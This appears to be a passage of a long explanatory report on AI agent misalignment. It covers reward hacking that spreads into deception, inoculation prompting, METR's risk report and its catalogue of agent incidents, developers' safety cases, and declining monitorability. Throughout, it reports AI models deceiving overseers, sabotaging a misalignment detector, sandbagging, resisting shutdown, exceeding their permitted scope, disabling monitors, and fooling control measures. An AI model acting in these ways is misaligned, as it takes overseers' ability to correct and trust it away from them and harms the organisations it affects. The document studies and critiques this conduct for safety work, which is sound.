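OpenAI's attempt to reduce "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, is a plausible source of the scope problem. The new model was better at avoiding such laziness, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise*. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it left impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. OpenAI has not established that this trade-off caused the regression, and plans to investigate.

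GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, never overstepped in OpenAI's own test of difficult and impossible tasks. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even within the same family, so developers have to repeat the tests each time they train a model further.

Withholding a model prevents harm to users whatever the model's motives, but only if tests reveal the fault before release, as OpenAI's did here. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within its permitted scope. A model that recognises such an exercise as a test could still pass it and behave differently in use, so developers also monitor models after release.

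## When cheating learned in training spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it also became deceptive in situations where deception could not help it pass a test. Developers usually treat cheating on coding tests as a fault in how a model does its tasks. This result suggests that an agent that exceeds its mandate and an agent with its own aims may sometimes be the same agent at different stages of training.

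Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier example in which a model was trained to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

### What Anthropic rewarded, and what else changed

Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find cheats by itself, so the researchers told the model about them. In one version of the experiment, they put hints in the prompt. In another, they first trained the model on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers) that described the cheats. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to cheating. A typical cheat ends the program before any test has run, so that no test can fail.

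The model lied and engaged in sabotage, although its training rewarded passing the tests and never rewarded either behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. In one sample, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, so it prepared a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

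A single sample of reasoning is poor evidence of a settled goal, because the model may have been imitating the kind of AI it had read about. The sabotage is harder to dismiss because a weaker detector does not help a program pass its tests, so the model was no longer just taking an assigned task too far.

### Preventing, retraining and permitting

The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest is to prevent the cheating, so that there is nothing to spread, but it is hard to find every loophole. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training tasks before they started and still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run, some for loopholes and some for broken tasks. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct repair in the project's history. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers had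 an agent search the tasks for cheats, closed the loopholes it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. This routine is sensible, but a model that improves during training may find a loophole that the agent missed.

Ordinary safety training uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide further reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that it removed the misalignment in Anthropic's chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed this. Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that training on beneficial traits improved conduct well beyond the subjects they trained on.

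Anthropic's third remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the loophole open and changes the training prompt to say that using it is allowed. The researchers then test the model with ordinary prompts that don't give this permission. The method cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic says it now uses it in Claude's training as a backstop for cheats it fails to notice. If cheating had raised the rate of some harmful behaviour to 20 per cent, a reduction of that size would leave 2 to 5 per cent, while safety training at its weakest would leave 14 per cent.

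### Why permission can stop the spread

The usual explanation is that a model's original training text links cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding a cheat that the model recognises as forbidden therefore also makes the model more likely to act like someone who does forbidden things. If the model has been told that the cheat is allowed, cheating is compatible with being a helpful assistant, so the reward changes the model's character less.

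A simplified calculation shows how forbidding cheating in the prompt could lead training to reinforce rule-breaking. Suppose a model acts as an obedient assistant in 95 per cent of attempts and as a rule-breaker in 5 per cent. If the prompt forbids cheating, suppose the assistant cheats 1 per cent of the time and the rule-breaker 50 per cent. The rule-breaker then produces 0.05 × 50 / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1), or 72 per cent, of the rewarded cheats, so training on them mostly strengthens the rule-breaker. If the prompt permits cheating, both might cheat 50 per cent of the time, and the rule-breaker would produce only 5 per cent of the rewarded cheats. A stricter ban that cut the assistant's cheating to 0.1 per cent but left the rule-breaker's at 50 per cent would raise the rule-breaker's share to 96 per cent.

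This fits Anthropic's finding that strict warnings against cheating made the wider misalignment much worse. That finding applies to training in which cheating still earns rewards. When a model is in use and cheating earns no reward, a ban can help, as it did in Ghosh's tests of Sonnet 5.5.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a developer could permit cheating in advance. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and repair loopholes. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. Jose and Stastny then rewarded it for cheating on altered coding problems based on ImpossibleBench, and scored it on ten measures of misalignment, including blackmail and framing a colleague.

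The documents did not protect the model. On a scale where higher is worse, the four runs with documents averaged between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, so the four runs with documents would have the highest scores by chance only about once in 126 times. Some of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made blackmail more likely, but the result held when the researchers left out the blackmail test. An ordinary inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

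Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could add a belief but not break the existing link between cheating and bad character. In a second experiment, their documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which the model did not already associate with cheating. Learning to cheat then did strengthen that preference. They used one model and far fewer documents than a large developer could, so more training might work. Their result is still a reason not to rely on what a model says about its values when predicting how later training will change it.

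### Replications that failed

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently, reaching about 4 to 12 per cent on a combined score in the worst cases. According to Jose and Stastny, the institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation, though so little misalignment appeared that a reduction would have been hard to measure.

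Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, got an even clearer negative result. They trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without giving them hints or documents. Both models found cheats by themselves and also cheated in some unfamiliar settings, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But they scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

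Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to make cheating spread to other behaviour by adding a prompt that called it a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Cheating fell and then recovered, but it did not spread. The calculation with two characters would have predicted that it would, so the calculation must leave something out. These models may have learned a collection of tricks that had little to do with character. Hints and documents may encourage a model to treat cheating as a single trait with bad associations, whereas a model that finds many different cheats may never connect them. Both models could still become broadly misaligned, and did so when the researchers trained them to imitate harmful examples.

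| Experiment | Models | Did cheating spread to wider misalignment? | Did permission help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Claude model in training | Yes, on all the study's tests | Yes, a reduction of 75 to 90% |
| UK AI Security Institute | OLMo 3 and gpt-oss | Sometimes | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes, to about the level of models that never cheated |
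| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | Almost never | Not tested |

A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post recalls several unpublished attempts that also failed, so the published record may overstate how reliably cheating spreads. Misalignment also seems to spread unreliably when models learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. However, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a successful reproduction in open models, where reinforcement learning with an AI grader caused stronger misalignment than imitation did.

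Cheating may spread more readily to other ways of pleasing a grader than to hostility. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of flattery from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, though the training had not rewarded flattery. Training a model to flatter raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

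### What permission does to cheating itself

Inoculation, which gives the model permission to cheat during training, is meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but the model may still cheat. Jose and Stastny note that this permission can make the model learn to cheat faster. A model that earns its rewards by cheating also learns less about solving the problem, so permission is a poor substitute for fixing the task.

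Researchers don't yet know how much a model will cheat once the prompt no longer permits it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on arithmetic puzzles nearly 100 per cent of the time while the training prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that instruction. But Jose's post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts did not cleanly reduce misalignment on a dataset of more realistic cheats. Anthropic also found that longer training weakened inoculation in some cases.

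Bad behaviour suppressed by an inoculation prompt in training can return when a later prompt resembles it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate several kinds of bad behaviour with such a prompt, then varied the wording. When one training prompt had told the model to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could later bring back the suppressed persona. The model seems to have learned to react to the form of the prompt more than to its meaning.

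Anthropic's version may be less prone to this. Its model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both features helped. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers from its own examples, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the exact training prompt, against 21.6 per cent when another model had written the examples. Including the reasoning cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The study did not test reinforcement learning, so how much risk remains in Claude's training is unknown.

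Researchers have tried replacing the written permission with an invented label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the label marked a "quarantine" setting, but later mentioning a sandbox raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.38. This is a problem because "sandbox" is a common word in agents' instructions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a label that nobody can type. It made two of three models much less likely to write expected test answers into their code than ordinary inoculation did. However, a plain description of the cheat still brought it back in one of those two models, and the method failed on two other kinds of bad behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help developers find such triggers. It reports that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly also produce internal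 activity similar to that produced by the training prompt.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that cheats may be repeating a trick, or it may be trying to work out what its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking and have developed a way to measure it. A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards, so it can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score. A model can also cheat without considering the grader, for example by always skipping difficult tests.

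Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make two copies of a model and train them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy learns that graders prefer a compact way of writing loops in code and that users prefer the longer form. The other learns the reverse. The measure, called the grader gap, is

grader gap = (rate of compact code in the first copy) − (rate of compact code in the second).

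If the first copy writes compact code 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model follows the users' preference over the grader's. The two preferences need to conflict because a model told only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on this belief, and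 the early version was much less affected by it.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, apparently the ones from Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and changed far less for Kimi K2.5. If these are the same models, gpt-oss had learned to follow its grader without becoming hostile, and the misalignment tests did not detect the change. Jose and Stastny's results are a reason for some caution about beliefs that come from synthetic documents, but a belief that didn't take hold would more likely shrink the gap than create one.

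OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how o3 reasoned more and more about graders and oversight during training. The model showed no malicious persona and no misaligned behaviour on two of the tests from Anthropic's study. This is weaker evidence on whether cheating turns into hostility, because the model had rarely succeeded in cheating during that part of training.

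### Why the order of remedies matters

Penalising the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* raises the same danger for scheming. A developer should therefore fix the tasks and graders first, and keep at least one monitor whose findings never affect the model's rewards. If the same monitor is used both to penalise cheating and to check whether the penalties worked, a fall in its alerts could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that the monitor can no longer detect it.

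This ambiguity arose with OpenAI's o3. In a test that pressured the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent before safety training to 0.7 per cent in the released version. Reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. On an impossible coding task, this reasoning hardly changed, falling from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The same doubt applies to the results of OpenAI's anti-scheming training.

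### When a habit calls for stronger remedies

The experiments show that rewarding cheats can produce deception and sabotage in some models, and that permitting the cheats during training can prevent much of it. They are weaker evidence about released models, because Anthropic supplied the knowledge of the cheats, and the models in Jose and Stastny's experiment ended up cheating nearly 100 per cent of the time, which a developer would probably notice. Anthropic's review of Claude's four intrusions also found no goal beyond the assigned task.

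The first stage of the process can nevertheless occur in real training. It did in the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which probed its environment more often as one training run went on. It is unknown whether anything more had begun to spread in that model.

The distinction between the two causes still helps explain a particular act, but it is less reliable for labelling a model permanently. A developer who finds a cheating habit early can repair the tasks, or permit the cheat during training if the repair has to wait. If training keeps rewarding the habit, the developer should test the model again, including on agentic work and with prompts like those used in training, because chat tests may miss the problem. Once a model sabotages work that doesn't affect its score, clearer instructions and a way to give up are no longer enough. The developer then needs adversarial monitoring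 and control protocols, even though the model at first cheated only to pass its tests.

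## Safeguards that assume the agent may be hostile: METR's risk report and the developers' safety cases

Adversarial monitoring and control protocols take time to build, so a developer who waits for proof of sabotage will probably not have them when they are needed. Building them earlier means spending resources on protection against a kind of agent that nobody has clearly seen outside artificial tests. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR tried to establish how much harm agents could already do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they use those models.

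### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a priority.

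Poor judgement was the agents' main limitation. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher working inside Anthropic wrote 32 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models told the effective strategies from the ineffective ones little better than chance. METR expected poor judgement to become less of a safeguard, and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

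An agent can have a motive for a rogue deployment without wanting power. Training rewards agents for convincing a grader that they have solved a problem, and agents usually work with limited computing power. An agent that is running out could improve its chances of convincing the grader by taking more. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which a task required Claude Opus 4.6 to use GPT-3.5, an older model, but the account it had a password for had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free model and used that instead.

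Opus 4.6 broke its instructions for the sake of the task. An agent that set up unauthorised copies of itself for the same reason would be exceeding its mandate rather than pursuing its own aim, but the company would still have to find the hidden copies. This is the best argument for building some of the stronger safeguards now, because it doesn't depend on showing that a model is hostile.

### The catalogue of 44 incidents

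Some of the evidence about motive comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which so far lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenarios.

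METR graded each incident separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, although seven of them came from its own system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and faults.

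Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained the answer key for its task and submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious. Such deception is consistent with score-seeking, because an agent that cheats has to hide it to keep the credit.

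These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and chose the 18 that looked most interesting in a quick review. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 incidents and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of frequency. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for the previous model.

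The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if the companies had applied it. However, the list would not include an agent that had escaped all monitoring, and the finding predates OpenAI's disclosure in October that two of its agents had disabled safety monitoring.

### How much the absence of power-seeking shows

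METR found routine overreach and deception by agents on hard tasks, but knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It considered reported incidents, the kinds of behavior that training rewards, and the findings of the companies' own testers, and gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment. It relied mostly on public reporting, and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

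The strength of this evidence depends on how likely companies were to notice and disclose an attempt. Suppose agents had made three serious attempts to gain power. If companies had a 50 per cent chance of catching and disclosing each one, the chance that all three stayed unknown would be one in eight. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, it would be 73 per cent. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that agents made no clumsy attempts, but poor evidence that they made no careful ones. Careful attempts were unlikely in the spring of 2026 because agents were bad at stealth, but that reassurance will no longer hold if they improve.

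### OpenAI's safety cases

Developers have started to explain in writing why their safeguards should be enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 29, 2026, the day after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring.

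OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The table shows what OpenAI's main proposals could achieve against each kind of agent.

| Proposal | If the agent only wants to finish its task | If the agent has an aim of its own |
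|---|---|---|
| Clean up training tasks and penalise cheating | Removes a main source of the behaviour | Does little about an aim that never affects the score |
| Strengthen sandboxes and the systems around them | Closes shortcuts outside the task | Limits the harm, unless the agent finds a weakness |
| Monitor live, alert staff and pause the run automatically | Stops overreach that nobody foresaw | Works if the agent's actions or reasoning reveal its purpose |
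| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Helps staff to reconstruct what went wrong | Also stops the agent from covering its tracks |
| Set limits on how often a model recognises tests | Keeps test results informative | Matters more, because the agent may behave well only when tested |

OpenAI proposes to have versions of its newest models attack its sandboxes to find gaps. This should work well with a model that tries hard at whatever it is asked to do. But a model with an aim of its own could hold back and leave a weakness unreported, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure. The proposal would be stronger if people and older models also attacked the sandboxes.

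The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by OpenAI's staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, covers those stages too and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Once a model is in wider use, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and the controls in the product.

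thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September proposal would be enough but thinks that it would be a great improvement if OpenAI put all of it into practice. That is a reasonable verdict on a document that mostly describes intentions. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for failing its standards, which is some evidence that it will act on an unfavourable result.

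### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about existing models, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside overview, the report is 186 pages long and formalises the threat from misalignment more fully than the threats from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons.

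Anthropic's argument on misalignment rests on eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then divides possible faults by whether it knows about them and how widely they appear. It expects little harm from known faults, or from severe unknown faults that appear only in particular contexts, and it thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either. The case closest to a hostile agent is a severe unknown fault that affects the model's behaviour generally. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a fault existed.

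Anthropic therefore has less confidence in its safeguards against a thoroughly hostile model than against one with narrower faults, and its conclusion depends heavily on the model not being hostile. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that the model is hostile and the safeguards fail to contain it is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the true chance of hostility were 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 4 per cent with the same safeguards.

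Anthropic supports the judgement of "very unlikely" with evidence from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, a review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each of these, on its own, makes such a fault only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests could make both the alignment tests and the evidence from earlier models misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

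The company also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support the earlier rating. ITmedia's Japanese trade press article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to the models' conduct in controlled and often extreme tests. Mythos 5 misled users about the quality of its work and tried to bypass the limits of its test environment. When several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Most of this conduct could have helped the model complete its task or score well, so the higher rating is not evidence that Anthropic had found a hidden aim. The report covers the period up to July 15, before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations.

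The report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent. METR published an outside review on October 20. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes it as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion at the company's request. Because they worked only from Anthropic's account, they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but could not check the evidence. METR's researcher inside Anthropic, who tested the monitoring directly, could provide a stronger check.

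A developer must also decide what to do if it cannot make a convincing safety case. Anthropic's current safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. As thezvi recounts, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticizes the company for this change, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary flexibility. A company may have good reasons to want that flexibility, but a safety case gives outsiders less assurance if failing to make one has no fixed consequence.

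### What the safeguards are worth against an overzealous agent

Much of this protection is useful even if no model is ever hostile. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, require two people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which protects the weights from careless agents as well as scheming ones. OpenAI built the monitor for its long-running model because the model was persistent and failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. Live monitoring could also have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone having to determine the agents' aims.

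But stopping an overzealous agent does not get its work done. A developer who relied on containment alone, without giving the agent clearer instructions or permission to give up, would have to keep stopping the same behaviour.

Developers generally monitor their models with other copies of their own models, which might cover for one another. They can check for this by planting examples of misconduct and seeing whether the monitor reports them. According to 80,000 Hours, the companies mostly do not yet think collusion is a problem and do not run such checks at scale. The checks would help even if the models are not colluding, because a monitor can also miss misconduct by mistake.

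### What they cost

Monitoring takes staff time as well as computing power. OpenAI wants its live monitor to have high recall, meaning that it should miss very little, but this usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions a day, of which ten are harmful, and flags 95 per cent of the harmful sessions and 1 per cent of the others. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts, of which only nine or ten would be real. They might start dismissing alerts by habit, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts, and pausing every flagged session would interrupt about a thousand harmless ones.

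Delay is probably the larger burden for a developer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one reason and the possibility that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability as another. The second reason would have justified part of the delay even if OpenAI had been certain that Astra was not hostile, because a capable model can do great harm by accident or in the wrong hands.

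OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September. It has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer that takes precautions alone may fall behind its rivals, whereas a shared rule would slow them all. The argument is sound, though it also suits a company that has already accepted that disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. The more harm a hostile agent could do, the less likely hostility needs to be to justify the additional precautions.

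### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats in the same way without writing this down. METR's work inside Anthropic shows how much monitoring depends on seeing the reasoning. A METR researcher playing a hostile model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR says they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming.

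METR judged that the most capable models of early 2026 could not plan such an attack without writing down their thinking, because they needed the chain of thought for any long reasoning. It therefore concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. The companies had also told METR that they did not deliberately train the reasoning to look legible, which made it more likely to be an accurate record of how the model reached its decisions.

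This conclusion became less secure in September, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. In November, OpenAI described a more general pattern of monitoring becoming harder as models become more capable. This is a problem for safety cases, because the models that could do the most harm would also be the hardest to monitor through their reasoning.

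A decline in monitorability matters less with an overzealous agent. If the agent deletes a database or enters a system outside its scope, the action is visible, and a reviewer that sees only commands can often block it. An agent with an aim of its own may take steps that each look like ordinary work, and its reasoning may be the only place where their common purpose appears. The decline therefore weakens the safeguards most against the kind of agent developers built them for. It would also make the absence of reported power-seeking less reassuring, since companies would be less likely to notice an attempt.

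Developers can avoid making the problem worse by keeping the automated graders used in training from seeing a model's reasoning, as OpenAI proposed in September. This would remove one incentive for the model to hide misconduct, but it may not reverse a decline that has some other cause.

OpenAI's two leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose requiring developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model before they pass an agreed capability threshold. They would define the threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without passing the threshold. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce it.

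If monitoring becomes less reliable, a developer can compensate during training by strengthening containment, as OpenAI has done by cutting its training systems off from the internet. A customer whose agent has to send emails, buy things or change a live system cannot isolate the agent this way, and would have to depend more on its alignment training.

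## What a wrong diagnosis costs, and how to choose a remedy when the cause is uncertain

Anyone who picks a remedy for a misbehaving agent is also guessing at the cause. In each of the ten cases below, a developer or researcher acted on such a guess, or tested it in replays, and could see the result. The cases of Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking come from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model after its developer catches it doing something harmful.

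| Case | Presumed cause | Remedy | Result | Does the result support the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro resists shutdown | Conflicting instructions | Give the shutdown priority | It complied every time | Yes, though a model that disliked shutdown but obeyed clear rules would also comply |
| GPT-5 cheats on impossible repair tasks | No acceptable way to fail | A way to stop and ask for help | Cheating fell from 54 to 9% | Yes for GPT-5, but the exit did much less for Claude Opus 4.1 |
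| Gemini 3 Pro breaks a rule about which tool to use | No guidance for a broken tool | Say what to do if the tool fails | The rule-breaking stopped | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking writes known answers into its solution | Poor judgement | Make it note after each turn whether it risks doing this | It stopped | Partly, since a model that feared detection might also stop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Unstated limits | Forbid access | It stopped in replays | Yes |
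| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | A mistaken belief that the internet was simulated | Clearer signs that it was real | It more often said the internet was real, but acted much as before | No |
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project | Not knowing that the maintainer was real | 16 clarifications | It continued in all 25 runs | No |
| OpenAI's agents take over a package server | A security fault | Close the gaps and revoke the credentials | Agents reached the internet again on July 8 | Only in part |
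| Claude Sonnet 4 blackmails and sabotages in simulations | A gap in safety training | Training on ethical advice | Misbehaviour fell from 22 to about 1% | Largely, since the training did not resemble the tests |
| A model sabotages because researchers gave it a hidden goal | An aim of its own | Alignment training | Sabotage fell, but some prompts revived it | The cause was already certain, and the remedy was too weak |

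As in the shutdown tests, a remedy that fails is often better evidence about the cause than one that works, because an agent hiding its own aims may also obey a clear prohibition. An enforced limit that holds isn't evidence for either cause, because it stops both kinds of agent.

The table probably makes diagnosis look easier than it is, because researchers are more likely to publish a change that stops a behaviour than one that does nothing. The behaviour is also hard to interpret. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out that testers find much of it by deliberately searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use, and that it often has a harmless explanation.

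### Treating an agent with its own aims as overzealous

Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that its developer uses to monitor it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* compares two explanations: the agent may have been trying to make the program faster, or it may have meant to escape oversight. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough in the first case, but in the second the agent will look for a way around it. Either way, a developer who installs the filter may see no more deletions, at least for a while, and could easily take this as proof that the agent was only confused.

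Clearer instructions and permission to give up both give an agent a better way to handle its assigned task, but they don't address the cause if the agent misbehaved in pursuit of its own aims. Retraining is at least meant to change the agent's disposition, though it may not succeed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model's deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

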